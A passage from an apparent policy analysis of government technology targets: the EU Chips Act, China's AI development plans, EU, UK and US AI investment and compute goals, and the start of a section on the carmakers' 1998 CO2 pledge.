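The Commission expects these investments to raise EU capacity by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030. That is growth of just under 4% a year, compared with 5% a year in Europe during the decade of the failed 2013 strategy. The two growth rates may not cover exactly the same factories, and wafer counts don't reflect the value of the chips. But there is no sign in these figures that the Act has made capacity grow faster.

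The auditors also warned of "deadweight", meaning subsidies for projects that companies would have carried out anyway. Companies may start some projects before the Commission approves their subsidy, which speeds up the work but favours those willing to go ahead without public money. In a sample of 14 large recipients, approved public funding rose fourfold between the 2014–2020 and 2021–2027 budget periods, from €2.3 billion to €9.2 billion, while the recipients' own planned spending more than doubled, from €6.1 billion to €14.1 billion. For each public euro, the recipients planned to spend about €2.70 of their own money in the first period and €1.50 in the second. The drop could mean that governments were funding riskier projects, or that companies had learned to ask for more.

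Some projects clearly predate the Act. Intel announced in September 2023, the month the Act took effect, that its Irish factory had begun using ASML's most advanced type of machine, so the Act cannot be why Intel built that plant. Before the Commission published the law, it and research institutes had also settled much of the plan for the Act's pilot lines, which are small facilities for testing new production methods.

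The case for the subsidies is that other governments were offering them too. The US government, for instance, set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and a company choosing between continents will compare offers. The Dresden plant is probably the best example of a factory the EU would not have without the subsidies, because TSMC had no factories in Europe and could have expanded elsewhere. The effect of the subsidy is harder to judge for STMicroelectronics, which already had factories in Sicily.

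Chastanet, a Commission official quoted in Science|Business, blamed the likely miss on a massive increase in investment by other countries and said that the Act had kept Europe's share steady while the world market doubled. The Act's role is doubtful, because the auditors expected the first approved factories to reach full capacity between 2028 and 2032, so they can hardly have held up the EU's share by 2026. Companies that were already large before the Act, including ASML, were probably the main reason it held steady.

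### The 2026 revision

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement law, Chips Act 2.0. The explanatory memorandum in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) presents the new law as a way to help meet "the specific target on semiconductors" for 2030, but does not repeat the 20% figure. The Commission left the number to a separate review of its digital goals, planned for the same month. It would judge the new law by "evidence of strengthened security of supply", including the EU's share of world production, but the memorandum does not set a share that would count as success.

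This falls between redefinition and quiet abandonment. The Commission did not say it was giving up the target, and only the Parliament and national governments can remove the number from the 2022 decision. But the law that was supposed to deliver 20% would be replaced by one with broader aims. The Commission now admits that the "loss or delay of major investment projects" shows that Europe's technological independence has not yet materially improved.

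The new plan focuses more on chip design and on finding customers for European chips. In November 2026 the EU committed €525 million to chip designers, as Euronews reported in *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). The Commission also wants a factory for leading-edge chips, including AI chips, but expects pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Even on schedule, the factory would add almost nothing to the EU's share of world production by the 2030 deadline.

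This time the Commission did carry out an impact assessment, but its own quality-control panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version in January 2026 and passed a revised version in March with reservations. In that second opinion (European Commission, 2026), the board asked officials to state and justify the assumptions behind their targets. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) notes that the final text contains no operational objectives and does not seem to fully apply the usual test that objectives be specific, measurable and tied to a date. The Parliament and national governments aim to adopt the law by mid-2027 and could still add a numerical target, preferably one that a named government or institution can reach.

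## China's 2017 plan for artificial intelligence

China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, two years after Made in China 2025. The plan's main targets were amounts of money, which a growing industry can reach whatever other countries do. The EU, by contrast, could reach its chip target of 20% of world production only by growing faster than its rivals. By the Chinese government's figures, China's AI industry reached its 2025 target three years early and its 2030 target five years early.

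### Three steps to 2030

The State Council divided the plan into three steps, according to DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017). For each step, it set a target size for the "core" AI industry, a larger one for the related industries that AI stimulates, and a general goal for China's standing in the world.

| Year | Core industry | Related industries | Aim without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
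| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion | Keep pace with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; lead in some technologies |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion (about $145 billion) | Over 10 trillion | "The world's primary AI innovation center" |

To meet the plan's targets, the core industry had to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. Related industries had to grow by 38% a year in the first period and 15% in the second.

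The State Council gave no figure for 2017, so nobody could work out how much growth its 2020 target required. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used a private estimate of 15.2 billion yuan, which made the target a tenfold rise in three years. If the starting point had been 80 billion yuan, the target would have required growth of only 23% a year.

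### Several counts of one industry

The State Council's list of objectives does not define "core industry" or "scale", its word for size. Several organisations have since published figures that differ enormously.

The industry ministry put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, put the AI industry at $43.4 billion, or about 300 billion yuan, in 2020. Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds $40b in 2020* (2021) reports that the industry grew 15% that year, so CAICT's figure for 2019 must have been about 260 billion yuan, five times the ministry's.

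In its annual report on the industry, *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022), the consultancy iResearch defines the core as computer vision, speech and language technology, machine learning, knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and AI chips. It defines related industries as the other hardware, software and services that customers buy to use AI. Another consultancy, iiMedia Research, gives figures of 150 billion yuan for 2020 and an expected 400 billion for 2025 in *2025年中国智能硬件市场发展状况与用户行为调查数据*. These are exactly the government's targets, so they are probably not independent measurements.

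| Billion yuan | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, core industry | | 150 | | 400 |
| Industry ministry, core industry | 51 | | Over 400 | Over 1,200 |
| CAICT, AI industry | About 260 | About 300 | | |
| iResearch, core industry | 116 | 159 | 248 (forecast) | 487 (forecast) |

China met the 2020 target easily on CAICT's count and narrowly on iResearch's. The industry would have had to triple in a single year to meet it on the ministry's count.

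Even with a clear list of products, analysts must choose what to count. iResearch includes autonomous driving, for example, but 73% of that market in 2021 was products at the two lowest levels of automation, which assist a human driver. Adding up sales also counts the value of some products twice. Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip for 100 yuan to a company that builds it into a server and sells the server for 150. Total sales are 250 yuan, but if neither company buys anything else, they have added only 150 yuan of value between them. China's National Bureau of Statistics avoids this problem by measuring the wider digital economy in value added. Its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) reports 14.1 trillion yuan for 2024, or 10.5% of GDP, with a breakdown by type of industry.

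City governments publish their own totals. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan, which would be nearly half of the national core industry. Shanghai is an important centre for AI, but its government probably also counts more broadly than the ministry does.

The official figure for 2025 began as a forecast. In December 2025 CAICT expected the core industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). In January a vice minister still described the figure as expected, China Daily (2026) reported. By 5 March the minister, Li Lecheng, was presenting it as a result, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), although many Chinese companies had not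 yet published their accounts for the year. The ministry's job is to promote this industry, so it has an interest in the number it reports, as did the English hospitals that supplied their own waiting times.

### Was the target too low?

The early success could mean that the planners aimed too low, or that AI advanced faster after 2017 than anyone expected. For the 2025 target, the timing is evidence against the second explanation. In June 2022, the minister at the time, Xiao Yaqing, announced that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the boom in generative AI.

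A wider count explains the figures better. The ministry reported growth of 700% between 2019 and 2022, equivalent to doubling every year. CAICT had found growth of 15% in 2020, while iResearch had found 37% for 2020 and estimated 26% for 2021. The Global Times article that reported the 700% figure also cited another Chinese research centre's forecast that the industry would reach 600 billion yuan in 2026 after growing 24.8% a year. That forecast implies a size of about 200 billion yuan in 2021, half of what the ministry announced the following June. If the ministry did widen its count after 2019, it redefined the target, whether or not it meant to.

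The boom probably did help with the 2030 target. The ministry's figures imply growth of about 44% a year between 2022 and 2025, when hundreds of millions of people in China began using generative AI.

On iResearch's narrower definition, the 2017 targets for the core industry look slightly cautious. In January 2022, before the boom, iResearch forecast that the core industry would pass 400 billion yuan in 2025. At the same pace, it would pass 1 trillion in 2029, a year ahead of the target. The targets for related industries look far too ambitious. iResearch put these industries at 569 billion yuan in 2020, against a target of 1 trillion, and forecast 1.7 trillion for 2025, against a target of 5 trillion.

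Neither verdict shows whether the plan itself made a difference. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who followed the plan from China, thinks it did. He explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that a national plan of this kind signals to local officials what their superiors will reward. The officials then start their own projects, and investors follow the expected subsidies. After 2017 a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan saw a surge of new companies and research, though he accepts that nobody can fully separate the plan's effect from the momentum the field already had.

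The central government's direct spending was smaller than the plan's ambitions might suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated with low to moderate confidence that public spending on AI research in 2018 came to a few billion dollars. It was much more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions.

### Leadership in theory, talent and computing

In 2017 the State Council acknowledged that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and was seriously short of top researchers. But it named no statistic for judging its promises of theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and world leadership by 2030, so officials can choose the evidence afterwards.

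They prefer to cite the popularity of Chinese models. Li said in March 2026 that China led the world in downloads of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. This is a real achievement, but downloads measure use, and people also choose a model because it is free. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics describes Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" that concentrate on spreading open models.

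The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 suggests that the government does not think it has achieved its aims for theory and talent. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government still wants to speed up breakthroughs in the fundamental theories of AI and calls AI an urgently needed university subject. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points to another old problem, which is that Chinese discoveries come disproportionately from state universities and institutes that are often poorly connected to the companies that could use them. He reads the new plan as a tacit admission that this gap is growing.

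The government did better on an aim it could achieve by itself. It had promised initial AI regulations by 2025 and has issued several, including rules for generative AI in 2023.

Computing capacity is the clearest obstacle to the 2030 aim. According to China Daily, China had 1,590 exaflops of computing capacity for AI in 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). That total does not show how advanced the chips are or how much of the capacity is used. US export controls restrict access to the most advanced chips, which the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, describes as a key vulnerability. Beijing has also told some of China's largest technology companies not to buy chips from the American company Nvidia.

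Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem. The state is therefore trying to get more from the chips it has. Chinese organisations use cloud services less than American ones, at about 28% against 60%, and many run their own small data centres. These data centres compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently than large cloud companies would.

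### The 70% and 90% goals

In August 2025 the State Council set new targets in a policy called "AI Plus", which promotes AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) gives the English text. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council set no numerical target for the size of the "intelligent economy", saying only that its core industries should be "growing rapidly" by 2027.

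Readers disagree about what the 70% and 90% refer to. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article for a Chinese state newspaper, interprets them as adoption within the six fields. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, interprets them as a share of large parts of the economy, and the newsletter Geopolitechs as a share of the population. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese policy specialists, and got different answers. He considers the targets close to impossible, but also "more gestural than actual", because nobody can measure them.

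The choice of measure could decide the result:

| Possible measure | End of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI users as a share of the population | 42.8% |
| Generative AI users as a share of internet users | 53.5% |
| Manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan that use AI | Over 30% |

The figures for users come from Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and Li gave the one for manufacturers. The share of the population using generative AI rose by 25 percentage points in 2025. At that pace, it would be well past 70% by the end of 2027. But only 80% of the population uses the internet, so 90% could not be reached by 2030 unless many more people went online. As a share of internet users, 90% looks feasible.

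A penetration rate also counts shallow and deep use alike. If 100 factories each have ten production stages, and 90 of the factories use AI in one stage, the penetration rate is 90% of factories but only 9% of stages. A government that has not chosen between these measures can report the higher one. It can also count occasional users, or every phone with a single AI feature.

The Chinese government defined its target for 5G use more clearly than its target for AI devices. A list published by China's Ministry of Commerce sets a target of 85% for personal use of 5G mobile networks, measured as 5G phone users divided by the population. For AI devices, the definitions came after the target. In 2026 several ministries introduced national standards that define an "AI terminal" and grade how intelligent it is, according to China Electronics News. If the lowest grade counts towards the target, the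 usual replacement of old devices may be enough to meet it.

Singer predicted in September 2025 that the plan would fail for lack of money. Investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to its lowest level in a decade, local governments were short of funds, and a hospital may need years of development work before AI fits its routines. Part of this forecast now looks weaker, because several Chinese chip and AI companies have raised money on the stock market and large banks have lent more to technology firms. Singer's point about hospitals still holds, but China could meet a loosely measured 90% target without the deep changes that he thinks it cannot afford.

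### The five-year plan of 2026

Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. But none of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI, and the section on AI Plus contains no numbers. The closest indicator is the digital economy's core industries as a share of GDP, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The government labels this target "anticipatory" and eight others, such as those for grain and air quality, "binding".

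One target from the 2017 plan is still in use. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's planning agency, said that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). iResearch's figures showed China falling behind on this target, but a broad enough definition of "related" would make it easy to meet.

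Local governments are already copying the AI Plus targets. In July 2026 Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopted the 90% goal for the city and added a target of 250 billion yuan for its intelligent economy. Local officials will have to report progress on a rate that the State Council has not defined, which gives them a reason to choose a generous measure. According to Schaefer, earlier regional targets led local governments to race to build data centres, often without regard to whether the power grid could supply them or anyone needed them, and the new plan gives the central government more control over where data centres are built.

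## AI investment, computing and adoption targets in the EU, the UK and the US

In 2018, a year after China published its AI plan, the EU set a target for AI investment. It later added targets for how many companies use digital technologies such as AI and for how much computing capacity Europe has. The UK set a computing target in January 2025. That November, the US government gave its energy department a series of deadlines for a research programme called the Genesis Mission, the first of them due within 60 days.

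| Target | Due | Who holds most of the means | Starting point when set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: €20 billion a year of AI investment | The 2020s | Companies and national governments | A rough outside estimate |
| EU: 75% of companies using cloud, data analysis or AI | 2030 | Companies | One year of data on AI |
| EU: at least three times the data centre capacity | 2030 to 2032 | Data centre companies | Not part of the target |
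| UK: at least 20 times the public AI computing | 2030 | UK government | 2 or 21 exaflops, depending on the year |
| US: steps of the Genesis Mission | 60 days to one year | One department | Not needed for most steps |

### Twenty billion euros a year

The European Commission adopted its first Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018. It aimed to make the EU the world's leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI, and set a target of €20 billion in total public and private AI investment from 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed.

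The auditors found no documented assessment supporting the €20 billion or the expected split between public and private money. The Commission had not specified how to measure the investment, and it had not collected data on each country's AI sector before writing the plan. The best baseline was an outside study, which estimated that in 2016 Europe invested €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in AI and North America €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion. On those figures, €20 billion a year was six to eight times Europe's 2016 level, but only slightly more than the high estimate for North America.

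The EU easily met the first part of the target. The Commission's research centre estimated investment at €7.8 billion in 2018, €10.7 billion in 2019 and €16 billion in 2020, a total of €34.5 billion against a target of €20 billion. Over those three years the gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled. As with China's targets for the size of its AI industry, the EU could meet this target while falling further behind the country it hoped to overtake. The Commission did not raise the target when it revised the plan in 2021.

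The EU probably passed its yearly target of €20 billion soon after 2020, when investment was four-fifths of that amount and had grown by half in a year. This is hard to confirm because the research centre's mandate covered only 2019 to 2021, and the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023.

### What the Commission could track

The Commission could track part of its own spending. It had promised €1.5 billion of EU research money for 2018 to 2020 and €1 billion a year after that, about 5% of the yearly target. The auditors counted €1.4 billion for the first period and €1.4 billion for 2021 and 2022. The second figure was €0.6 billion less than promised because the EU's new research programme started late. But the Commission had not consistently labelled AI projects before 2021, so the auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning", which misses AI projects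 whose titles don't contain those terms.

The Commission knew much less about the rest of the money:

- **National spending.** It could not identify how much each government was contributing to the target. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI.
- **Private spending.** Two partnerships with industry reported €4.8 billion of private investment, above their targets. The figures came from an anonymised survey, and the auditors could not determine whether they were reliable. The Commission then gave the next partnership a private investment target about a third as large as the previous two combined.
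- **What counted as AI.** A pilot scheme invested in young AI and blockchain companies. The auditors checked a random sample of 20 and found convincing evidence of AI or blockchain innovation in only six. More than half of the money went to companies outside the EU.

### Coordination with member states

The Commission used the open method of coordination, as the EU had done for the Lisbon Strategy. The plan's only coordinating body was a group of national officials with no detailed mandate. The group hardly discussed research priorities, although research received the largest share of public support for AI.

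The plan also set governments a deadline of June 2019 to publish national AI strategies. Only ten met it, and five of those had published their strategies before the EU plan existed. Four countries still had no strategy in mid-2023. The auditors credit the plans with prompting national strategies, though some came late. They also point out that the EU already had a way of matching national measures to its climate goals, and that the open method did not rule out something similar for AI.

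The Commission intended to review progress every year but completed only one internal report, in 2022. Of 38 Commission actions due in 2021 or 2022, 20 were late. The Commission was responsible for these actions itself, so a lack of power over national governments cannot explain most of the delays.

The auditors recommended that the Commission agree national investment targets with governments by the end of 2024, and reassess the EU total from 2025. In November 2024 ministers in the Council of the EU accepted the need for measurable targets and indicators, as long as they added no burden for governments or for the recipients of EU money. That condition is difficult to meet, because only governments and companies know what they spend.

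### Three-quarters of companies

The 2022 decision that contains the EU's 20% chip target also sets a target for at least 75% of EU companies to use one or more of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. The European Court of Auditors describes this as a target for 75% of companies to use AI, which would be much harder to meet.

Eurostat began collecting data on companies' use of AI only in 2021, so the EU had a baseline but no trend when it set the target. The figures below, for companies with at least ten employees, come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

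| Year | Companies using AI | Odds (users ÷ non-users) | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | 0.08 | |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 0.09 | About 3% a year |
| 2024 | 13.5% | 0.16 | 77% |
| 2025 | 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 2030, if 75% used AI | 75% | 3 | 64% a year needed |

The share of companies using AI itself would have to rise by 11 percentage points every year to reach 75% by 2030. It rose by 6.5 points in 2025, the biggest increase so far, and at that pace it would reach only 52.5% in 2030.

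Adoption probably won't follow a straight line, though, because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the odds (the ratio of users to non-users) grow by a constant percentage each year. To meet the target, the odds would have to rise from 0.25 to 3 in five years, or 64% a year. They grew by 77% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. If they continued to grow by 60% a year, about 72% of companies would be using AI in 2030, just short of the target.

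Two years of fast growth are weak evidence for a five-year forecast. The curve assumes that almost every company will eventually use AI, but many small companies may see no need for it. Adoption also varies widely between countries. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that 42% of companies in Denmark used AI in 2025, but only 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania. Denmark's share rose by 14.5 percentage points in a year, so a rise of 11 points is possible in one country, but the EU needs to average 11 points a year for five years.

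Governments can advise and subsidise companies, but the companies decide whether to use AI. One of the EU's main instruments was a network of advice centres called European Digital Innovation Hubs. EU law required the network to be in place by April 2022, but most hubs started in January 2023. The share of companies using AI barely changed between 2021 and 2023 and rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, so new products probably did more than EU policy to increase it.

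### Three technologies in one measure

Counting cloud computing, data analysis and AI together makes the target easier to meet and the result harder to interpret. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 45 use cloud services, 30 analyse large sets of data and 20 use AI. If the AI users and the data analysts are all cloud users too, the combined rate is 45%. If no company uses more than one of the three, the rate is 95%. The true rate depends on the overlap:

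largest single share ≤ combined rate ≤ sum of the shares (at most 100%)

A company that rents an online database counts towards the target even if it uses no AI, so the EU could reach 75% while most companies did not use AI. The combined rate can also stay the same when AI use grows. In the example, this would happen if the number of AI users doubled to 40 and all of them were already cloud customers. This overlap is likely because many companies use AI through cloud services.

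In 2030 the EU could therefore accurately report that it succeeded on the combined rate but failed on AI alone. The AI figure is the better guide to whether AI policy is working, though like China's "penetration rate" it does not separate shallow use from deep use.

### Tripling Europe's data centres

In April 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also wants capacity to fully meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. A draft of the plan gave dependence on data centres outside the EU as a reason for expanding capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *EU sets out plans to ‘at least’ triple its AI datacentre capacity*.

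The target is to triple capacity, but it doesn't specify a unit or a starting level. Capacity could mean electrical power, floor space or the number of chips, which can grow at very different rates. The deadline is also imprecise, at five to seven years. Tripling in five years requires growth of about 25% a year, while tripling in seven requires about 17%. DatacenterDynamics reported the deadline as 2032, the end of that range.

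Private companies build and own most data centres, so the Commission's main instrument is a proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to encourage them to invest. The tripling target does not depend on who owns the data centres. If American cloud companies built them all, Europe would have more computing capacity on its territory but would still rely on foreign companies to run it.

One of the plan's two smaller targets for publicly backed facilities is for AI factories, which are centres built around the EU's public supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can train AI models. The European Commission wanted at least 13 operating by 2026. This was mostly a promise to finish work already under way, since DatacenterDynamics listed 13 AI factories when the plan came out, seven of which the EU had announced in late 2024. Another Commission summary gives the number as 19 or more.

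Each AI gigafactory would hold around 100,000 advanced AI chips, four times as many as an AI factory. The European Commission promised "up to" five and hoped to raise €20 billion for them through a fund called InvestAI, or €4 billion each if it built all five. The wording means the Commission could build one or none and still meet this commitment. In June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the Commission was still describing public support for the gigafactories in the future tense.

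In *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, Juijn and Janků called the plan bold and focused but warned that carrying it out would be harder. Intel's cancellation of its Magdeburg factory, planned under the Chips Act, supports their caution.

### Twenty times what?

The British government can buy public computers itself, but it has not always kept its promises to do so. In 2023 a Conservative government announced an £800 million supercomputer for Edinburgh. Labour won the election in July 2024 and cancelled the project a month later, saying the Conservatives had not set aside the money.

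In January 2025 the UK government accepted a recommendation to expand "sovereign" computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, one of 50 in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government also kept Edinburgh's existing machine, Archer2, running until November 2026, SCL reports. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with £750 million.

A twentyfold increase does not set a specific target without a starting level. In an infographic from January 2026, the UK government put AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, so the target would be 40 exaflops if measured from 2024 and 420 if measured from 2025.

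| Starting year | Starting level | Twenty times that | Growth needed each year, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 exaflops | 40 exaflops | 14% |
| 2025 | 21 exaflops | 420 exaflops | 82% |

To its credit, the government chose the harder target of 420 exaflops.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, presents Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as progress towards the twentyfold expansion. But the 420-exaflop figure is twenty times a starting level of 21 exaflops, which already includes Isambard-AI. That machine must account for most of the 21 exaflops, because capacity jumped in the year the government switched it on. Measured from 21 exaflops, the expansion had not yet begun at the end of 2025. The next step was to increase the supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026.

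According to the same report, the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The government wrote the list, did the work and judged the results itself, although it publishes a dashboard where outsiders can follow each action. Much of the reported progress consists of launches, funding and plans. For example, the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data centres get planning permission and power, but the data centres still had to be built.

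Outside assessments were less favourable. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called 38 out of 50 "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) argued that money had reached the industry but questioned whether the infrastructure was keeping up. Both are commentaries on the government's own account, not audits of the kind the European Court of Auditors carried out.

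The government has committed £2 billion to the expansion. It has more control over this target than the Commission has over any of its three, because it can buy the machines itself. But the 2024 cancellation showed that a new government can withdraw the money. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so different ministers may be accountable for the result in 2030.

### The Genesis Mission

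The shortest deadlines are in an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told the secretary of energy to build one platform that combines the government's scientific data, supercomputers and AI models, so that researchers can make discoveries faster. The order sets deadlines in days:

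| Due | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges | 26 listed |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing resources | Unclear, internal step |
| 24 March (120 days) | Identify first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data | Unclear, internal step |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories that use robots | Unclear, internal step |
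| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform | Demonstration on video in July |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president | Public fact sheet that day; the report itself is internal |

The department's list of 26 challenges comfortably met the required number. It is harder to judge whether the department sent the list on time, because the order told the secretary to send it to the president's science adviser and set no date for publishing it. According to slides published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the challenges came from an exercise in late 2024, a year before the order. Officials had received 134 proposals, selected 33 and merged overlapping ones to leave 26. The deadline may have prompted the department to make this existing work public.

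The department probably met the platform deadline too, though not convincingly. It showed the platform in July, before the August deadline, after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience and impressed others. The following month, GovCIO Media reported the launch of the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computers across the department's laboratories and is better evidence of a working system than the video. The order told the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, subject to available money, so the department would have complied even if it had tried and failed.

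The order did not require the department to publish anything for the three steps in the middle of the table. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the energy official who directs the mission, said in November 2026 that preparing existing datasets for AI still needed a huge effort. This does not prove that the department missed the March deadline, because the order had asked only for a first set of data and a plan.

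These deadlines were easier to meet than the EU's targets because they fell on one named official, who runs the laboratories and supercomputers involved, and most of them required a list, a review or a plan. The department did not need companies to change their behaviour or 27 governments to agree. The public deadlines may also have pushed the department to do work it would otherwise have put off, which could explain why it showed an unfinished platform on video a month early.

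### Congress and the ten-year goal

Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale without Congress. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, but both chambers rejected the request. Senators then proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not agreed on a final budget in late November. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in money, computing time and access to AI models. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has also had to reject reports that his office was diverting money from other research to the mission.

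The Department of Energy now aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. This is the mission's largest target, but it does not appear in the order. The department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the first anniversary lists results including 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux and an expansion from 26 challenges to 33. The department can deliver and count these inputs and outputs, but none of them measures scientific productivity.

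The order does tell the secretary to report each year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publications are the easiest of these to count but the least reliable guide to progress, because AI can help researchers write twice as many papers without doubling their discoveries. Unless the department chooses an indicator and records a baseline soon, nobody will be able to tell whether it reached its goal by the mid-2030s.

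## Industry pledges with deadlines before AI

President Trump can dismiss an energy official who misses the Genesis Mission's deadlines, but no outsider has that power over a company that misses a deadline it set for itself. Companies often set such deadlines when they want to avoid a law that legislators are considering. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut their cars' emissions, and some of the largest chocolate companies promised in 2001 to end the worst child labour on the farms that supply them. Both industries missed their deadlines. American manufacturers halved their toxic releases on schedule under a voluntary programme in the 1990s, though economists disagree about how much the programme contributed.

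### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In June 1996 EU ministers agreed that new cars should emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was 186 grams. The European Parliament wanted legal limits, while the Commission preferred to negotiate with ACEA, the European carmakers' association. To reassure the Parliament, the Commission declared in June 1998 that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed. ACEA formally sent its commitment four weeks later.

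The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) reprints the European carmakers' pledge. Eleven companies, including Volkswagen, Renault and Fiat, promised through their trade association, ACEA, to cut the average CO2 emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level. ACEA made the pledge on the assumption that the EU would pass no new rules on fuel consumption or CO2 while the industry kept its promise. Japanese and Korean carmakers later promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

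The promise had a target level, a date, a baseline and an indicator for which governments would collect the data themselves. But it was a promise by the association, not by any one company, and its terms barred official reports from mentioning individual companies' results. A company could therefore keep the profit from selling heavier cars while the whole industry shared the blame for the higher average. The interim figure for 2003, 165 to 170 grams, was an estimate, and ACEA stated that it was not "a commitment of any sort". The Commission said it would review the agreement and consider a law if the industry missed that range.

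| Year | European carmakers' average (g/km) | Equal yearly steps to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 185 |
| 2000 | 169 | 168 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157 |
| 2006 | 160 | 147 |
| 2008 | 152 | 140 |

The 1995 figure comes from ACEA and the European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA Commitment on CO2 Emission Reduction from Passenger Cars* (2002), and the rest from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

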